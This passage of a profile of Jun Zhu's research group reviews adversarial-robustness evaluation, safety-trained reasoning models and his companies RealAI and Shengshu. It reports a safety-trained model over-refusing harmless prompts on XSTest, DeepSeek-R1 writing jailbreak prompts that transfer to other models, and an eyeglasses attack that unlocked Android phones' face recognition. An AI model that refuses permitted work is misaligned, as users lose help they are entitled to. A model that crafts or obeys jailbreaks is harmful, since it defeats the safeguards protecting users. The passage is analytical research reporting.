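where E is the average over perturbations drawn from p, L is the model's loss, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Without the entropy term, the best p would put all its weight on the single worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. The small weight λ prevents this. In the main version, each perturbation starts as a draw from a bell curve, and a squashing function then keeps it within the budget. The model trains on five draws at a time, which makes training about five times slower.

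They also measured robust accuracy more strictly, counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in the set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the new method scored 50.6% and ordinary adversarial training 48.3%. A rival method fell from 70.9% under 20-step PGD alone to 37.4% under the full set, which shows how much testing with a single attack can overstate robustness. Black-box attacks, which have less information about the model, did less damage than white-box ones. The opposite result would have suggested that the defense merely hid its gradients.

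The advantage was smaller in a better-tuned comparison. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with training settings from another group, which had stopped training early and chosen the weight decay carefully. Under 100-step PGD, the new method then scored 55.0% and ordinary adversarial training 54.2%. The settings and a somewhat larger network had raised ordinary adversarial training by almost five points, from 49.4%, so they account for most of the improvement to 55.0%.

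Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, showed that this was a general problem. Papers that proposed improvements had used inconsistent basic settings, such as weight decay and the training schedule, and these differences could matter more than the improvements. A slightly different weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, about three times the gain that distributional training had shown in its main test.

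Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss,

(λ/2)‖w‖²

where w stands for all the model's weights and λ here sets the size of the penalty. It discourages large weights and so limits how closely the model can fit its training data. This is especially useful in adversarial training, which is prone to what researchers call robust overfitting: the model keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked images it has not trained on. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) describes the balance. Too small a λ allows overfitting, and too large a λ leaves a model that fits even the training data poorly. Pang and colleagues settled on one set of baseline settings and retrained earlier defenses with it, which gave the best results then known. So the paper both corrected the field's comparisons and improved its models.

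Zhu's group also built ARES, a benchmark that plots accuracy against attack strength. These curves can reveal errors that a single score doesn't show. For the diverse ensemble, a plot of accuracy against the number of attack steps would still have been falling at step ten, a sign that the attack needed more steps. Another check is to allow very large changes to the image. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to half its range can turn every image the same flat gray, so no classifier can do better than guess. Tramèr and colleagues found that another group had reported nearly 40% accuracy for its defense on ten categories under those conditions, which was possible only because the attack had failed.

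### Diffusion models as defenses

The group later returned to generative models. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) uses a diffusion model as the classifier itself. The model can use a label as a hint when predicting the noise in an image. To classify an image, the method adds known random noise, has the model predict that noise for every possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. If the image shows a cat, the noise should be easier to predict with the hint "cat" than with the hint "truck". The method is close to Zhu's early Bayesian work. A low prediction error means roughly that the image is probable given the label, and Bayes' rule turns that into the probability of the label given the image.

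The main drawback is the amount of computation. Classifying a picture takes one network evaluation per label for each noisy copy. With 10 labels and 100 copies, that is 1,000 evaluations, while an ordinary classifier needs one. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels it would be 100,000, unless the method first narrows down the candidate labels or reuses some of the work.

Purification instead adds noise to the input, uses a diffusion model to remove it in the hope that the adversarial perturbation goes with it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Like the 2017 denoiser, it cleans the input before classifying it, so a fair test has to compute gradients through both the cleaning and the classification. This is harder with a diffusion model, which cleans in many steps and uses fresh randomness each time. A diffusion classifier has no separate classifier to attack, but it also averages over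 random noise, and mixup inference showed how easily randomness can make a defense look strong when the attack used to test it is weak.

One way out of this cycle is to prove robustness, and the group later developed a certified version of the diffusion classifier. For a given image, certification guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer, however skilled the attacker is. The guarantee covers only the kind and size of change specified in the proof.

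### Teaching language models to reason about safety

The problem is different for language models because an attacker can reword a request freely, so there is no natural perturbation budget. Safety alignment also has to preserve helpful answers as well as prevent harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

*STAIR* (2025) trains a model to reason about risk before it answers. The model first learns to write its reasoning as separate steps. A tree search then explores several possible next steps from each point and scores where they lead, taking safety into account. Training on pairs of steps from the search teaches the model to prefer the better step in each pair. The process repeats with the improved model. *STAIR* also uses search when the model is answering users, which improves responses but takes more computation. The training data cover both helpfulness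 and safety, so that the model doesn't simply learn to refuse.

*RealSafe-R1* (2025) fine-tunes reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on examples of safety-aware reasoning. A separate study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), found that the original DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company.

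The *RealSafe-R1* comparison with SafeChain, another safety-trained variant of DeepSeek-R1, used versions with eight billion parameters:

| Test | RealSafe-R1 | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmfulness of answers (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 91.73 | 90.07 |
| AIME 2024, harder competition mathematics | 50.57 | 40.48 |

RealSafe-R1 was safer and better at mathematics, so safety training need not reduce reasoning ability much. But mathematics scores don't measure whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes such questions, RealSafe-R1 refused considerably more of the safe prompts than DeepSeek-R1 did at every model size, which could be a serious problem for a customer-service or medical chatbot.

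The perfect StrongREJECT score also comes from unmodified prompts, in which the harmful request appears openly. Like the oblivious tests of the denoiser, this leaves out attackers who adapt to the defense. Someone who knows that the model refuses plain requests will disguise them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that DeepSeek-R1 could write jailbreak prompts that worked on itself and transferred to safety-trained models from Google and Meta. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so anyone can use it to write such prompts against RealSafe-R1, or simply use DeepSeek-R1 instead of the safer version.

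## What has Zhu said about AI safety in China, and what do his companies do?

Zhu has argued that AI won't become secure until researchers change how they build it. He and two co-authors made this case in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), an article in the Chinese journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020). Bo Zhang, Zhu's former adviser, was the corresponding author. Zhu put his name to the article's position, but it's unclear from the article which of the ideas were his.

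### Third-generation AI

The first generation in their scheme is symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge down as symbols and rules and a program reasons with them. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers drew on 700,000 master games, and strong players helped them tune the 6,000 numbers it used to score a position. It could examine 200 million positions a second. People can follow a symbolic system's reasoning because each symbol has a meaning and longer expressions combine shorter ones. But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, and Zhang and colleagues judged symbolic AI still far from handling ordinary decisions, where information is missing. People also had to enter most of the knowledge by hand, and the article compares building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

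The second generation is deep learning, which learns from data instead. Training looks for the function f* with the lowest average loss:

f* = argmin E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer and L measures the error. Zhang and colleagues listed three assumptions under which f* approaches the true relation between inputs and answers as the data grow. The choice of network and loss function must not depend on the data, the number of examples must be very large, and the examples must be complete and free of noise. Real data are never both complete and free of noise, and Zhang and colleagues traced much of deep learning's fragility to this.

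They also blamed the features that networks learn. In one image classifier, an internal unit that responded to part of a bird's head also responded strongly to adversarial examples showing people, beer bottles and horses, which the classifier labeled as birds. Their other example used MI-FGSM, the momentum attack from Zhu's group. A network recognized a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of the attack, it labeled the picture a dog with 99.99% confidence.

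Incomplete data explains less than it seems to, because even a huge, noise-free data set would not guarantee robustness. The formula minimizes an average, and a function can do very well on average while failing on the rare inputs that an attacker searches for.

The third generation would combine the other two:

| Generation | Ingredients | Example in the article |
|---|---|---|
| First | Knowledge, algorithms, computing power | Deep Blue |
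| Second | Data, algorithms, computing power | AlphaGo |
| Third | Knowledge, data, algorithms, computing power | None yet |

The boundaries are loose. Deep Blue's developers extracted some of its knowledge from data from recorded games, and the Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, a technique much older than deep learning.

Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways to build a third-generation system. In the first, one part of the system handles perception using vectors (lists of numbers), another reasons with symbols, and knowledge guides the conversion from vectors to symbols. For example, a system would learn to find a dog's head, legs and tail, and combine them into the concept "dog". This should make it more robust, because a slightly altered photograph of the Alps still has no legs or tail, so the system could reject the label "dog". It could also explain an answer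 by naming the parts it found.

The second approach keeps everything in vectors, which computers process quickly, and tries to repair deep learning by adding knowledge during training. Zhu's Bayesian work takes this approach. A prior can express what people already know, RegBayes can add further constraints, and the resulting model can estimate how uncertain its answers are. The article recommends pursuing both approaches at once because too little is known about the brain to be sure of the first, and nobody could tell how far better algorithms would fix deep learning.

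The argument for robustness has a gap, because some network still has to find the head and legs, and an attacker can aim the perturbation at that network. The article is a review and doesn't test a finished third-generation system against attack.

It also presents the group's denoiser and diverse ensemble as effective defenses, but doesn't mention the adaptive attacks that had broken both. Zhang and colleagues concede that new attacks soon defeat many defenses. They think this is partly because deep learning only fits functions and lacks a human-like understanding of the problem.

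### The test of large models

Zhang and colleagues thought the flaws researchers had been finding in deep learning since 2014 were signs of a bottleneck. This was wrong as a forecast of what data-driven models could do. One of their examples was a system from Zhu's group that answered multiple-choice questions about a textbook picture and an accompanying passage. They wrote that performance on such questions was only slightly better than random guessing. By 2024, most of the multimodal models in the MultiTrust benchmark could reliably describe simple objects. That is a different task, but answering questions about pictures has also become a standard use of these models.

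Multimodal models are also closer to the article's second approach than to its first, since they process pictures and text together as vectors. Most of their knowledge comes from training data, and they don't need a separate store of symbols.

The article's warning about robustness has held up better. Most of the models tested in MultiTrust still failed on adversarial examples, so greater ability had not made them robust. This supports the article's criticism of data-driven AI but not its proposed solution. To test that solution, researchers would have to build a combined system and a data-driven one of similar ability, then attack each with methods designed for it.

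Zhang has since speculated that fully aligning a large language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers. He considered this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. The remark is hard to reconcile with the 2020 article, which set the goal of AI that fully reflects human intelligence and based one of its two designs on the brain. It also doesn't address whether the success of large models has weakened the case for adding symbols.

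### RealAI

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) came out of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Zhu co-founded it and listed it as an affiliation on the 2024 MultiTrust paper, but others hold the posts mentioned in coverage of the company. Tian Tian is chief executive, Zhang is chief scientist, and Xiao Zihao, another co-founder, has spoken for the company about deepfakes.

The company's early customers were businesses, including major Chinese banks, mobile networks and technology firms that wanted to protect their face-recognition systems. Its security platform combines tools for attacking and defending AI models with deepfake detection and privacy computing, which lets organizations analyze data without exposing it. A promotional description on China Daily says that Tsinghua provides technical support and that organizations in government, finance and critical infrastructure use the platform.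 It also says the platform is based on third-generation AI, which it credits to Zhang alone. It gives no test results, so the link to the theory may be little more than branding.

RealAI drew wide attention in January 2021 by demonstrating an attack on phones' face recognition. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reported that the company had tried to unlock 20 phones using glasses designed to fool it. All 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes, but the one iPhone, an iPhone 11, did not. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. RealAI also said it had passed the face checks of some government and financial apps and had opened a bank account online in the phone owner's name.

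The result matters because the attack worked through real cameras, which the group's face-recognition benchmark had not tested. But RealAI chose the phones, ran the test and sells protection against this kind of attack. Kang doesn't say how many attempts were made or how many people were impersonated, so the test shows that the attack was possible on these phones but not how reliably it worked. The iPhone probably resisted the attack partly because Apple's Face ID measures the depth of a face with infrared light, while many Android phones of the time relied on an ordinary camera image, but a test of one iPhone can't establish this.

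RealAI's researchers recommended that face-recognition apps include a module to check for adversarial examples. This is a reasonable precaution, but an adaptive attacker could try to fool both the face recognition and the check.

In 2024 the company moved into consumer products with RealBelieve, a program and browser plugin that scans web pages and video calls for AI-generated content and alerts the user. Xiao told Sixth Tone, in *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud*, that the launch of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had convinced him that new threats were coming. RealAI built the tool in three months, most of which it spent shrinking its existing detectors so they could run in real time on an ordinary computer.

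RealAI said RealBelieve could flag content that was more than 90% AI-generated within milliseconds. That claim gives little information about errors, which matter a great deal when fakes are rare. Suppose one video call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches every fake but wrongly flags 1% of real calls. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each fake it catches, and people may soon learn to ignore it. The 90% threshold is another weakness. Xiao said the company's biggest difficulty was that criminals increasingly mixed human and AI-generated material. Fraudsters can also install a public plugin and adjust a fake until the alert no longer appears.

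According to RealAI, losses from AI fraud rose from 16.7 million yuan in 2023 to 185.7 million in the first part of 2024. Sixth Tone also mentions a single Hong Kong case involving over $25 million, or about 180 million yuan at the article's exchange rate. If RealAI counted that case, it accounts for almost all of the 2024 figure.

RealAI now also sells protection for large models. In August 2026 Tian described it to the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) as an AI security company that works on both attack and defense (*这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏*, 2026). Its staff built a model for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and use it on mainstream large models. They also sell guardrails meant to keep a customer's model trustworthy, controllable and within the rules. Guardrails of this kind usually check a model's inputs and outputs, whereas RealSafe-R1 changed the model itself. Tian added that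 RealAI wanted to continue safety research as embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) develops.

*AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (可, 2026) reports that RealAI completed two funding rounds in July 2026, worth several hundred million yuan in total. The company plans to spend the money mainly on secure and trustworthy large-model systems, so that businesses can use large models in their critical operations.

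### Shengshu and Vidu

Zhu's other company, Shengshu (生数科技), generates the kind of material that RealBelieve is meant to detect. RealAI, Ant Group and Baidu's venture arm jointly incubated Shengshu, which started in March 2023. 钟 (2026), in *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元*, lists Zhu as founder and chief scientist, and his former doctoral student Fan Bao as co-founder and chief technology officer. Luo Yihang, who had worked at ByteDance's cloud business, became chief executive around March 2025.

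Shengshu presented its video model, Vidu, at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum in April 2024 and released it worldwide that July. Vidu makes video from text or images. Users can also upload pictures of a person, an object and a setting, and Vidu keeps them consistent throughout the clip. It builds on U-ViT, a 2022 design from the same team. U-ViT uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to remove noise in a diffusion model. When Vidu's Q3 version came out in January 2026, it ranked second on the video leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

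The company has since turned to world models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. Its Motubrain model, released in April 2026, is meant to control different kinds of robots across many tasks. Luo says that video generation and robot control can share one underlying model because both depend on space, time, cause and action. The 2020 article made a related argument, that machines can learn everyday concepts such as eating and sleeping only by interacting with the world. A robot that acts on a wrong prediction can do physical damage, so the robustness problems that Zhu's group studies would matter more in robot control than in video generation.

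Shengshu raised almost 6 billion yuan between February and July 2026, at least six times what RealAI raised in its two rounds. Xinglian Capital (星连资本) invested in both companies. In August, Bloomberg's sources said that Shengshu was considering a Hong Kong listing to raise more than $500 million, possibly in 2027, according to 信報財經新聞's *新股IPO丨AI視頻平台生數科技據悉考慮來港上市 阿里持股* (2026). Shengshu declined to comment. It had converted to a joint-stock company in March, a preparatory step for a listing.

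On 3 July 2026, Zhu introduced Vidu S1, a model for live interaction, at the Global Digital Economy Conference. It can hold a video call of unlimited length in which users direct a character by speaking. According to 钛媒体's *生数科技发布实时交互新模型 Vidu S1* (2026), a short news item, users can base the character on a real person and give it a custom voice. These features are useful for entertainment or customer service, but someone trying to impersonate a colleague or relative on a call would need them too.

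Zhu has therefore co-founded one company that detects synthetic media and another that produces it. This could help both companies, since a detector's developers benefit from early access to new generators, and a generator's developers can learn which marks make their output traceable. It could also create a conflict of interest, because better fakes increase the demand for detection. Coverage of the two companies doesn't document either possibility or quote Zhu on the subject. 钛媒体 also reports no comments from him at the launch about consent, labeling or misuse.

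### Zhu's own statements

Zhu's position on technical security is fairly clear. In the 2020 article, he, Zhang and Su said stronger defenses were urgently needed because attacks that transfer between models put deployed systems at serious risk. In its coverage of the Bard study, the South China Morning Post also attributed to him and Su a warning about misuse by criminals, which concerned attacks on chatbots, not deepfakes.

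No statement by Zhu, or declaration signed by him, has been found on regulation, technical standards or loss of human control. He may well have discussed these subjects in talks or interviews, so his position is unknown. The 2020 article calls for safe and trustworthy AI, but it proposes research rather than rules and doesn't discuss AI escaping human control.

Zhang has been much more explicit. In a 2022 speech at the internet conference in Wuzhen, according to Logogram, he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He considered deepfake fraud a serious present danger but dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons. He wanted legal constraints and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse, and thorough evaluation and supervision throughout development and use to prevent accidents. Elsewhere he has argued that intelligent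 machines need some freedom, so humans cannot control them completely. Logogram notes that his post at RealAI gives him some incentive to emphasize security. Zhu has a similar commercial interest through the company, but there is no evidence that he shares Zhang's views on control or regulation.
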